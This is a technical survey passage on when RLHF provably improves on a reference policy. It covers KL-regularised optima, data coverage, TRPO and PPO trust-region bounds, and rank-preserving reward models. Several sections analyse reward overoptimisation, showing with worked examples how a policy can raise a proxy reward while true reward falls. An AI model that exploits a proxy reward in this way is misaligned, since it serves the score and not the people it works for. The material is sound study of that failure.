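# When does RLHF provably improve on the reference policy? Guarantees for converged policies and the data coverage they need

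## What RLHF optimises and what it means to beat the reference policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers take a model that can already answer questions, collect human judgements on pairs of answers, fit a numerical score to those judgements, and train the model to produce answers that score well. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA 2 among the models trained this way.

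A higher score does not necessarily mean a better model, because the score is only a proxy for what people want. Several theorems guarantee that the trained model is better than the one it started from, or at most slightly worse. Each theorem applies to a particular reward, policy and supply of data, and the literature uses "monotonic", "converged" and "coverage" in several senses each.

### From comparisons to a reward

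A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the complete text the model returns. The theory treats the model as a policy π(y|x), which gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. A real model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but most of the theorems treat the whole response as one action. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this a reasonable simplification because each new token is added to the text so far and nothing outside the model adds randomness.

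*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) divides the standard RLHF process into four stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which usually produces the reference policy, π_ref. In the second, a person or a scoring model chooses between two responses to the same prompt. The third stage fits a reward to those choices, and the fourth trains the policy against that reward.

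The usual model of the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden true reward, and that only the gap between two rewards matters:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r_true(x, y₁) − r_true(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal hidden scores, each is preferred 50% of the time. The higher-scoring response is preferred 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% if it is 3. A single hidden score also rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Developers then fit the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. This fitted r is the proxy reward, and the true reward remains unobserved.

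The formula uses only differences in reward, so the comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. As Chen and colleagues point out, adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt changes no predicted choice. This shift does not harm the trained policy, but it means the average scores from two separately fitted reward models are not comparable.

### The objective and its exact optimum

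RLHF does not simply maximise the proxy reward. It maximises

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the responses that π gives them. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It equals zero when the two policies agree and is positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference. (Some papers put β on the reward side, or write 1/β or 1/η for the price. Here a small β always means a weak penalty.)

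This objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The formula multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is called an "exponential tilt" or "Gibbs policy". The shift above is harmless because a constant added to every reward for a prompt cancels in the division.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a very short proof that π_β is the unique maximiser of J. For a single prompt, any policy q satisfies J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖π_β). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is zero when q equals π_β and negative otherwise. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the penalty singles out one solution where reward alone can leave many tied.

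Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the proxy reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. At β = 1 the weights are 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544 for B. They sum to 1.344, so the optimised policy gives B a probability of 0.544/1.344, or about 40%.

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL from the reference |
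|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.27 |

If people do prefer B, this is an improvement. If the reward model ranks the pair in the wrong order, every row after the first is worse than no training.

### What counts as beating the reference

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the goal of improving on the reference policy as achieving a strictly higher expected true reward. This definition does not include the KL penalty.

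Other work, including Song et al. and Xiong et al., scores policies by J with the true reward in place of the proxy. A policy with a higher J than the reference also has a higher average true reward. This is because the reference has no penalty, so its J is its average true reward, and the other policy must exceed that by at least the size of its own penalty. The converse fails, because a policy that gains 0.1 in true reward but has a penalty of 0.2 ends up with a lower J than the reference.

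### Three meanings of monotonic improvement

**Each update improves on the last.** This is the oldest sense of improvement. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) proves a result of this type for a procedure that repeatedly maximises reward minus a KL penalty for leaving the *current* policy. With single responses, keeping the current policy incurs no penalty, so the maximum of this objective is at least the current reward. Since the penalty is never negative, the new policy's reward is also at least as high as the old one's. This guarantee applies only to the reward being optimised, which in RLHF is the proxy.

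**The optimum improves on the reference policy.** For the proxy reward, this follows from the same two-line argument, with π_ref as the current policy. For the true reward, *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) shows that the gain from tilting equals the covariance, over responses drawn from π_ref, between the true reward and the tilt weight exp(r/β)/Z. So on any one prompt, the optimum improves the true reward exactly when the responses that the tilt makes more likely tend to be the ones people value.

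Rare responses can make that covariance negative. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that nearly always gives a good output and occasionally a bad one. The true reward is 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones, while the proxy gives 0 for good outputs and a positive margin for bad ones. Suppose 1% of outputs are bad, the margin is 1 and β is 0.2. The proxy looks accurate on samples from the reference policy, with a mean squared error of only 0.04. But the tilt multiplies the weight of the bad outputs by e⁵, about 148, which raises their share from 1% to 60%. The proxy reward rises from 0.01 to 0.60, while the true reward falls from −0.01 to −0.60.

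**The optimal policy's mean proxy reward never falls as the KL penalty β is relaxed.** This compares fully optimised policies, one for each β. Dymetman shows that log Z is a convex function of 1/β whose slope is the optimal policy's mean reward, and the slope of a convex function never falls. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the KL from the base policy never falls either. As 1/β increases, this KL grows at a rate of 1/β times the variance of the reward under the optimal policy at that β.

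The slope of the expected true reward in 1/β is the covariance between true and proxy reward under the *tilted* policy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses covariances of this kind to identify when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. A policy can therefore have a higher true reward than the reference but a lower one than it had at a smaller 1/β, because it now favours responses on which the proxy and true rewards disagree.

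*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible shapes for the true reward as optimisation strengthens: it rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. The paper's theorem allows at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but some bounded rewards have more. Suppose four responses have proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, true rewards 0, 1, 0 and 1, and reference probabilities proportional to 1, e⁻², e⁻⁸ and e⁻¹⁸. The reference earns 0.12, and the optimum earns 0.79 at β = 1/4, 0.21 at β = 1/8 and 0.98 at β = 1/14, so true reward rises, falls and rises again as β decreases. The familiar single peak can still be relied on for tilted policies if true reward first rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, which is a plausible assumption for a decent but exploitable reward model.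 These results compare optimal policies at different values of β. In a single training run, β stays fixed while the policy changes, so the overoptimisation curves that researchers record during training are separate evidence.

### What "converged" can mean

Theorems about "the RLHF policy" usually analyse the policy given by the tilt formula. Dandapanthula and colleagues explicitly make the "simplifying assumption" that post-training produces exactly this policy. Xiong and colleagues define a "policy improvement oracle", a hypothetical subroutine that returns the exact maximiser for any reward. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) object that this approach leaves the reinforcement learning itself out of the analysis.

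The guarantee of Nishimori and colleagues also idealises the data. It assumes a reward that minimises expected loss over the entire distribution of comparisons, in which every possible pair has some chance of appearing. A finite set of comparisons can only approximate this. A policy that exactly maximises a badly estimated reward has converged in the first sense but not in this one.

A fixed point is a policy that the next update would leave unchanged. Fixed points matter when training periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy. Each replacement changes the target, as *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes. With exact updates, T rounds at penalty β give the same policy as one round at β/T. In the two-response example, four rounds at β = 1 bring B to 93%, and further rounds push it towards 100%. The process converges only when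 the policy gives only top-scoring responses, so the penalty slows convergence without changing the end result. The paper's guarantee is more practical than most because it allows for imperfect fitting and finite data, but it too covers only the final policy.

A real run that stops after one epoch (one pass through the prompts) has not converged. It has taken a limited number of noisy gradient steps on a limited set of prompts, and one more step would change the weights again. The network may not be able to represent the tilted policy π_β, in which case the best it can do is the closest policy it can represent. By Dymetman's identity, the value of J at a checkpoint π is exactly β × KL(π‖π_β) below its maximum. But computing π_β requires a sum over every possible response, which Khalaf and colleagues describe as computationally prohibitive for language models.

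Li and colleagues extend the analysis to a finite training run. They distinguish the true optimum, a stationary point on n training prompts, and the policy after T gradient steps. For stochastic gradient ascent, the gap to the true optimum shrinks like T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms. Halving the first term takes 256 times as many steps. The result assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features and that the policy is trained on the true reward, so it does not cover the problem of optimising a proxy.

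Small gradients also don't prove that the policy has reached the optimum. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which reward rises at every step but the policy barely changes and remains far from optimal. An early checkpoint may also have a higher true reward than the optimum, if the proxy is wrong in the places the optimum would exploit. The theorem about the optimum doesn't determine how good the policy is in either case.

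### How well the data cover a policy

A reward model can only be trusted on responses like those in its training data. The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy π departs from that data. It is the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts x and responses y, where μ is the distribution that produced the data. If the reward model's squared error averages 0.001 over the data, that error can average as much as 0.1 under a policy whose coefficient is 100.

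Suppose that for one prompt the data contain response A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and that the reference policy produces them with the same frequencies.

- *Global coverage* asks about every policy. The worst one always answers C, with a ratio of 1/0.01 = 100.
- *Single-policy coverage* asks about one comparator, the fixed policy that a theorem measures the learned one against. A comparator that always answers B has a coefficient of 1/0.09, about 11.
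- *Local coverage* asks about every policy within a given KL distance of the reference. For a distance of 0.1, the most that C can reach is about 8%, so the coefficient is about 8.

Global coverage is infeasible for open-ended text. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, observes that even uniform data satisfy it only with a coefficient that grows with the number of possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses.

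Single-policy coverage is a much weaker requirement, but it gives a weaker guarantee. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a typical one, that the learned policy performs comparably to any rejection-sampling policy the dataset covers. Rejection-sampling policies draw several responses and pick among them by score. This guarantee is useful only if the data cover a good policy. The comparator can also be the reference itself, as in the work of Xiong and colleagues. One of their methods penalises uncertainty about how the new policy differs from the reference. Under a linear reward model, its exact solution is with high probability no worse than the reference, however poor the coverage.

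Local coverage suits RLHF because the KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference, but Song and colleagues warn that the largest ratio of policy to reference probability can grow exponentially even when the KL is bounded. If C's share in the example were one in a million instead of 1%, with the other shares barely changed, a policy within the same KL distance of 0.1 could answer C about 1.2% of the time, a ratio of roughly 12,000. If the reference never answers C, any policy that does has infinite KL.

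Response coverage differs from data coverage, despite the similar name. Huang and colleagues define it as the average over prompts of 1/π(best responses|x), which is how many samples the model needs, on average, to produce an optimal response. If C is the only optimal response in the first version of the example, that number is 100. It matches the data coefficient for "always answer C" only because responses have the same frequencies in the data and the model. If experts write the dataset so that C makes up half of it, the data coefficient drops to 2, but the model still needs 100 samples. Good data coverage helps the reward model score C correctly, but it does not ensure that the policy samples C during training.

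### Losses on individual prompts

The definition of improvement averages over prompts, so a policy can satisfy it while getting much worse on some of them. Suppose nine of ten equally common kinds of prompt each gain 0.1 in true reward, and the tenth behaves like the rare-bad-output example and loses 0.59. The overall gain is (0.9 − 0.59)/10, or 0.031. The policy beats the reference by the formal definition, even though it gives bad answers to the tenth kind of prompt 60% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference.

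## The older guarantee that every update improves the policy

A theorem about the exact optimum of the RLHF objective does not cover the checkpoints before it. An older line of theory, which began with general problems such as robot control, compares each policy with the one just before it. If a run starts from the reference policy and no update lowers the average reward, then every checkpoint is at least as good as the reference. However, the guarantee limits how far each update may move the policy, and for long responses that limit is far tighter than those used in real training runs.

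### Comparing two policies token by token

In this theory, a state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an action a is the next token. The *advantage* A_π(s, a) is the expected reward if the model writes a and then continues with policy π, minus the expected reward if π also chooses the next token. If the expected reward under π is 0.5 at some point in a response, and writing "therefore" raises it to 0.7, then "therefore" has an advantage of 0.2.

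Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the identity behind the later results, now known as the performance difference lemma. Write η(π) for the average reward of policy π, leaving out the KL penalty. For a reward that arrives at the end of the response,

η(new) − η(old) = average, over responses from the new policy, of the sum of A_old(s, a).

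The proof sums the advantages over a whole response. Each advantage is the change in the old policy's expected reward from just before a token to just after it, so the sum equals the final reward minus the old policy's expected reward at the start.

The lemma is exact, but applying it requires responses from the new policy, and during an update the trainer has only responses from the old one. The surrogate gain therefore scores the new policy's token choices at the states the *old* policy visits. It is accurate for very small policy changes but can be badly wrong for larger ones.

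Suppose a model answers a maths question either directly, for a reward of 0.5, or step by step, for a reward of 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong. The old policy works step by step only 1% of the time and gets 90% of those solutions right, so its average reward is 0.504. An update raises the step-by-step share to 50% but lowers the accuracy of those solutions to 20%. At the old policy's states, the extra step-by-step answers add 0.196, while the lower accuracy subtracts only 0.007 because it affects 1% of responses. The surrogate gain is therefore 0.189. But the lower accuracy affects half of the new policy's responses, and its average reward falls by 0.154.

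### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford controlled this error by changing the policy only slightly. In their method, conservative policy iteration, the new policy follows a proposed policy π′ with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. Their bound is

gain ≥ α/(1−γ) × (𝔸 − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α))).

Here 𝔸 is the average advantage of π′ at the states the old policy visits, and ε is the largest absolute value of π′'s average advantage in any one state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, so roughly 1/(1−γ) steps matter, or 100 when γ is 0.99. The benefit grows in proportion to α and the penalty grows roughly with α², so if 𝔸 is positive, a small enough α improves the policy.

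With rewards between 0 and 1, the recommended α is (1−γ)𝔸/4, which guarantees a gain of 𝔸²/8. For γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the new policy takes one action in 4,000 from π′, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

Unlike most of its successors, this method accounts for estimation error. It estimates 𝔸 from samples and stops when the estimate is too low to be sure of a gain. With high probability, every update it makes improves the reward earned from a chosen distribution of starting states. But Kakade and Langford note that an update cannot in general also improve the reward from the real starting states.

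They also show that how close the final policy gets to the best one depends on a coverage coefficient for states, which is the largest ratio of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often the learned policy does. A method can therefore improve at every update and still stop far from the optimum if it rarely visits states that an optimal policy visits often.

### The trust-region bound

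Mixing policies is awkward with neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the bound to any new policy:

η(new) ≥ η(old) + surrogate gain − C × KL_max, where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)².

In this version, ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the old and new action distributions in any state. In one of the proofs, the two policies run side by side with shared randomness, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. The surrogate accounts for the first time they disagree, so it has an error only if they disagree at least twice. This is why the penalty depends on the square of the chance of disagreement, which is at most the KL divergence.

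If the policy stays the same, the gain and the penalty are both zero, so maximising the right-hand side at each update gives a sequence of policies in which η never falls.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. For a surrogate gain of 0.01, the theorem guarantees a real improvement only if KL_max stays below 0.01/39,600, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. At that level the two policies choose different actions at most about once in 2,000 steps.

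Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that this leads to "prohibitively small steps". Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a fixed cap on the KL and averages the KL over states instead of using the maximum. It also ignores errors in the estimated advantages. Every experiment used a cap of 0.01. For the same γ and ε, the theorem's penalty at that KL is 396. The good results on simulated robots are therefore evidence for the algorithm but do not follow from the proof. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived a bound for steps with an average-KL cap, but that bound only limits how much worse the policy can get.

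The KL in these bounds measures distance from the previous policy, while the RLHF penalty measures distance from the reference. The two are the same at the first update and at the first update after each reference reset.

### What PPO keeps and drops

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and its variants are the standard algorithms for this kind of training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to match TRPO's reliability using ordinary gradient steps. PPO keeps the surrogate, which multiplies the estimated advantage of each sampled action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, but clips this ratio instead of imposing a KL constraint. With a clip width of 0.2, raising the probability of a good action stops increasing the objective once the ratio passes 1.2, and lowering the probability of a bad action stops increasing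 it once the ratio falls below 0.8.

The clipped objective, which the paper describes as a lower bound, is a lower bound on the surrogate, and the surrogate can overstate the real gain. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) likewise notes that without a KL term, the objective is not generally a lower bound on performance, and the reasoning behind the guarantee no longer holds.

Clipping also does not keep the ratio inside the interval. It removes the incentive to move further, but all actions share the same network weights, so gradients from other samples can still push the ratio out. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that PPO bounds neither the ratio nor the KL. Even if the ratio on the sampled action were bounded, the KL would not be, because the probability of some other action can fall towards zero. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) notes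 that if all ratios stayed within fixed limits, the total variation distance (the share of probability that an update moves from some actions to others) would be bounded too. But a clip width of 0.2 would still allow a distance of 0.1. Squaring that and multiplying by 39,600 again gives a penalty of 396.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe another problem with large vocabularies, which is that PPO can clip a small change in probability and leave a much larger one unclipped. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, PPO clips it because the ratio is 100, although the increase is only about one percentage point. PPO doesn't clip a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 19 points, because the ratio is 0.808.

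Clipping is still useful. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the PPO paper reports an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. But other training choices can also limit how much the policy changes. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) used a small learning rate without clipping, and the average KL between successive policies stayed under control in all eight environments.

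*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) proves a convergence result for a variant of PPO: the *best* policy among the first N updates approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√N. Under this guarantee, individual updates can still make the policy worse, and the result does not identify which checkpoint is best.

### How the bound grows with response length

Language-model training usually has no discount, so γ is 1 and the TRPO constant divides by zero. Qi and colleagues derive a replacement for responses of up to T tokens. The penalty is 2ξT(T−1) × TV², where ξ is the largest absolute reward and TV is the total variation distance between the old and new next-token distributions, in whichever state it is largest. With ξ = 1:

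| Response length T | Penalty per unit of TV² | Largest TV that guarantees a surrogate gain of 0.01 is real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 0.00071 |
| 1,000 | 1,998,000 | 0.000071 |
| 4,096 | 33,546,240 | 0.000017 |

The penalty is zero when T = 1, so treating the whole response as one action removes it, since an update cannot change which prompts arrive. Estimation then becomes difficult, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If an update makes every token in a 4,096-token response 0.1% more likely, the response becomes 60 times more likely, even though PPO's clip range allows each token's ratio to change by 20%. *RTPO* (2026) notes that clipping tokens separately cannot correct for this drift, and that the exact ratio is impractical because its variance grows rapidly with length.

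*EPIC* (2026) shows that the exact weight for each token is the product of the ratios up to and including that token, and limits how far this product can drift. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same product but needs variance control and clip ranges that depend on length. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets stricter limits on early tokens, because a change there affects every later token.

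Qi and colleagues also give a bound that avoids the worst-case state. Its penalty is 4ξ times the TV summed over tokens and averaged over old-policy responses, which looks much better for long responses. The bound can limit how much an update might hurt, but it can never guarantee an improvement, because the surrogate gain is at most 2ξ times the same average and so never exceeds the penalty.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to tighten the worst-case version. The classical argument assumes that the chance of reaching an unfamiliar context grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The paper bounds this chance through the accumulated KL, so that it grows only with the square root of the number of tokens, and derives another bound from the distance between the two distributions over whole responses.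 For 4,096 tokens, a per-token KL of at most 0.0001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the classical error bound is 1,677. The new bounds are 35 and 8.2, and further assumptions about total variation give 4.1.

The paper calls 1,677 vacuous because the maximum reward is 1, and 4.1 is vacuous for the same reason. The example also assumes that the two distributions over whole responses differ by a total variation of only 0.05, so the average reward cannot change by more than 0.05. The possible error of 4.1 is about 80 times that limit. To guarantee that a surrogate gain of 0.01 is real at this length, the square-root argument needs a per-token KL below about 3 in 100 million, which is 48 times looser than the classical requirement but still far from achievable.

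The proposed algorithm computes the KL at every token and discards the whole response if any token exceeds a threshold. In the experiments this threshold was 0.05, more than a million times too loose for the guarantee. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that discarding responses can't restore the guarantee. The theorem requires the KL to stay within the threshold in every context the model could reach, so if any response has to be discarded, the bound has already failed.

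They also give a bound that does not need that condition. It starts with the gain on the accepted responses, then subtracts the share of discarded responses and the total variation between the old and new response distributions. This bound cannot guarantee an improvement either, because the gain is never larger than the total variation.

The condition can fail before training has changed any weights. Developers often generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences can lead the two programs to assign different probabilities to the same token. In models that route each token to a few specialised subnetworks, such a difference can send the token to different subnetworks. Li, Liu and colleagues give the example of a token with probability 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. The "old policy" in the theorem is the one that generated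 the responses, so this mismatch counts as part of the update.

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the TRPO bound to other measures of distance, including chi-squared. The bound keeps the factor 1/(1−γ)², so it is still infinite without a discount. The practical algorithm clips an estimate of the distance, and it improved on a standard PPO variant by up to 50% on mathematics and 14% on coding.

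There is good evidence that limiting the size of updates, as trust regions do, helps in practice. Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should reach 100%. Methods with no limit collapsed, while those that limited the estimated distance from the policy that generated the responses came close to 100%. At most 0.5% of updates caused the collapse, and they all sharply cut the probability of tokens in low-scoring responses. However, a stable run can still include updates that lower the average reward.

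### Which reward improves

The theorem requires exact advantages as well as a small enough update. In the TRPO example with γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 in every advantage can change the surrogate gain by 0.01, which is the entire gain. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward, but many RLHF systems include the KL penalty in the reward, and that penalty changes with the policy. If the trainer holds the penalty fixed during an update, the calculated gain in the RLHF objective is too high by β times the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one.

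More importantly, in RLHF all of these results concern the proxy reward. Qi and colleagues also ran their method with a learned reward model on two sets of open-ended prompts, and the reward model's score rose faster and further than with a PPO variant. Even if every update had met the theorem's conditions, the theorem would not guarantee any improvement in true reward.

In the earlier example of a model with rare bad outputs, every update that raised the proxy reward would lower the true reward by the same amount. Ruling this out in a proof requires assuming some link between the two rewards.

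## A proof that the converged policy wins when the reward model ranks responses correctly

The simplest assumption linking the reward model to the true reward is that both rank responses in the same order. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the converged policy has a higher true reward than the reference policy, however wrong the sizes of the reward model's scores are. They also argue that common training losses learn the right order from unlimited comparisons, even when some labels are wrong. The result about the policy is sound, but the argument about learning the order needs stronger conditions than the paper gives. Neither result applies to a checkpoint saved before convergence.

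### The assumptions and the theorem

The paper works with a finite set of responses to one prompt and makes three assumptions:

1. *Preferences agree with the true reward.* People choose one response over another more than half the time exactly when its true reward is higher. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this.
2. *The comparisons cover everything.* Every pair of responses has a positive probability of appearing in the data.
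3. *There is room to improve.* At least two responses differ in true reward, and the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

A proxy reward is *rank-preserving* if it scores one response above another whenever the first has the higher true reward. It may order responses with equal true reward in any way. By Theorem 1, under the third assumption and for any β > 0, the exact optimum for a rank-preserving proxy has a strictly higher expected true reward than the reference policy.

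Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Its expected true reward is 0.70. A proxy that scores the responses 0, 0.5 and 3 ranks them correctly but gets the gaps badly wrong. At β = 1, the optimal policy under this proxy gives C 80% of the time, and the expected true reward rises to 1.70.

Now suppose the data compare only B and C, which breaks the second assumption, and the reward model scores A, B and C as 3, 1 and 2. It ranks B and C correctly, so it has perfect accuracy on its data, but the data don't constrain its score for A. The optimal policy produces A 81% of the time, and the true reward falls to 0.31. Direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, can fail in a similar way when the data omit some responses.

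### Why the right order is enough

The proof tracks the expected true reward of the tilted policy as 1/β increases from 0, which gives the reference policy, to its value at the optimum. Each response's log-probability changes with 1/β at a rate equal to its proxy reward minus the average proxy reward under the tilted policy. The derivative of the expected true reward with respect to 1/β is therefore the covariance between true and proxy reward under that policy.

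A covariance is also half the average, over two independent samples y and y′, of

(r_true(y) − r_true(y′)) × (r(y) − r(y′)).

If the two rewards rank responses in the same order, these factors never have opposite signs, so the product is never negative. It is positive whenever the samples differ in true reward. That happens with positive probability, because tilting never reduces a response's probability to zero. So the true reward rises along the whole path.

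This argument proves more than Theorem 1. With a correct ranking, the optimum's true reward keeps rising as β falls, so the rise and fall that Khalaf and colleagues describe cannot occur. If exact optima get worse at smaller β, the reward model must have misranked some responses. The argument also applies to each prompt separately, so the optimum cannot gain on most prompts while losing on others. The ranking only has to be right within each prompt.

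The published proof uses a different argument and contains a small error. The proof of one lemma relies on the claim that the better of any two responses gains probability. In the example above, B is better than A but falls from 30% to 10%, because probability shifts from both to C. The lemma can be proved using the best and worst responses instead of an arbitrary pair.

Correct ranking is sufficient for improvement but not necessary, since the covariance can stay positive even if the proxy misranks some responses. Correct ranking also doesn't guarantee a gain of any particular size. If the proxy in the example scored A, B and C as 0, 0.001 and 0.002, the true reward would rise only from 0.7000 to 0.7006.

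### Learning the order from comparisons

Training a reward model minimises a loss ℓ(z), where z is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss is usually the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)). A loss is *classification-calibrated* if minimising its average on a single pair gives the higher score to the response that most people choose. Under the first two assumptions, the reward function that minimises such a loss over the whole distribution of comparisons is rank-preserving (Theorem 2).

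The proof treats each pair separately, but a reward function has to fit all pairs with one score per response. This is not a problem for the logistic loss when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the true reward then fits every pair perfectly. The first assumption alone is too weak.

Suppose people choose A over B 51% of the time, A over C 51% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, and each pair appears equally often. A beats both others, so it has the highest true reward. But minimizing the logistic loss here ranks responses by average win rate (51% for A, 74% for B and 25% for C). The fitted reward puts B first and predicts that 67% of people prefer it to A. If the true rewards are 3, 1 and 0 and the reference policy is uniform, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 almost always answers B, and the true reward falls from 1.33 to about 1.00. Theorem 2 therefore also requires that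 a single reward function reach the lowest possible loss on every pair at once.

Corollary 1 extends the guarantee to wrong labels. It uses *symmetric* losses, for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z). If each label has a probability ε of being wrong, the expected loss on an example is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + εK.

As long as ε is below one half, the noise shrinks the differences in loss between reward functions but leaves their order unchanged. The logistic loss does not have this property.

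Nishimori and colleagues also allow the error rate to depend on whether the preferred response came first or second in the pair. They argue that randomly swapping the responses after labelling makes this equivalent to ordinary noise, but swapping them afterwards cannot restore lost information. Suppose A always comes first, 30% of people prefer it, and 40% of choices for B are recorded as choices for A. A then wins 58% of the recorded comparisons, as it would if 58% of people preferred A and every choice were recorded correctly, so no loss function can distinguish the two cases. Randomising the order before people choose fixes the problem, and B then wins 62% of the recorded comparisons.

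### How the symmetric losses perform

One experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit earning the higher reward. The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs with some of the labels flipped, then measured how often each model scored the larger digit higher.

| Loss | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
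| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp (symmetric) | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged (symmetric) | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

The sigmoid and ramp losses are clearly more robust to noise. The unhinged loss, 1 − z, does poorly even with clean labels, and the gap in Theorem 2 explains why. This loss keeps falling as the score difference z grows, so training pushes each digit's score to one end of the allowed range, −20 to 20. The digits 5 to 9 win more comparisons than they lose, so their scores go to 20, while the scores of 0 to 4 go to −20. Such a model correctly ranks the 25 pairs with one digit from each group and guesses on the other 20, which gives an expected accuracy of 77.8%, close to the observed 77.7%.

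The language-model experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't train a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the tilt formula to treat β log(π/π_ref) as the policy's *implicit reward*, then adjusts the policy until this implicit reward fits the comparisons. Nishimori and colleagues propose Symmetric Preference Optimization (SymPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one. They use the same kind of covariance argument to show that any policy whose implicit reward is rank-preserving beats the reference. This result would also apply to a checkpoint, but checking that its implicit reward is rank-preserving requires knowing the true ranking of every response.

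The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's answers with a reference answer to each prompt. With clean labels on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO won 84.5% of comparisons and SymPO with the sigmoid loss won 85.8%. With 40% of the labels flipped, they won 79.6% and 82.1%. On UltraFeedback, the same flipping lowered DPO's win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% and SymPO's from 63.3% to 60.7%. ROPO, an existing noise-robust loss, came close to SymPO in most conditions.

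These results support symmetric losses as a defence against random label errors. They do not test the theorem's main claim, because the comparison omits the supervised fine-tuned model used as the reference policy. Nishimori and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data, and that real errors are more common when two responses are similar. Bounds for finite datasets need other tools, such as the chi-squared penalties that a later section covers.

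### Checkpoints on the way to the optimum

Gradient descent does not usually follow the path of tilted policies. The following example, an original calculation rather than a published result, shows that a checkpoint can be worse than the reference policy even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

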